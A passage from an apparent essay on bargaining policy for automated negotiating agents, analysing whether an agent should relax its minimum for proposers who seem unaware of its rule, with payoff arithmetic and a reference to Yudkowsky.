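If proposers know that the agent accepts low offers in private, final deals, they have a reason to make their deals look private. A proposer could read the agent's policy, open a new account and pretend to know nothing about it.

Suppose the agent makes an exception and accepts offers of $20 or more from proposers who seem not to know the rule. Those who don't know it offer $20, and so do those who know it but convincingly pretend not to. Without the exception, the agent would average $12.50 from the first group and get $50 from the second. The exception therefore earns the agent more as long as fewer than 20% of the proposers who use it are pretending. If the agent accepted any amount, the pretenders could offer $1, and the limit would drop to about 13%. Even a private deal should therefore have a minimum at roughly the going rate, unless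 the agent has good evidence that this proposer would have offered less anyway.

The share of pretenders would probably grow once the exception became known. Proposers could also choose to remain ignorant instead of pretending. A company might forbid its purchasing software to read other agents' policies, so that it made every low offer in ignorance. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if an agent gives in to a program too simple to do anything except demand $9 out of $10, the agent's opponents will turn themselves into simple programs.

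The exception should therefore depend on something the proposer can't choose, such as whether the operator has published the rule or let anyone test it. A proposer who could have read the rule but didn't would face the lottery like everyone else. This would sometimes cost the principal money when the proposer's ignorance was innocent. An agent with a published rule would also have very few private deals in which to use the exception. If nobody can discover an agent's rule and later proposers won't see its refusals, nearly all its deals are private, and it should usually take the going rate.
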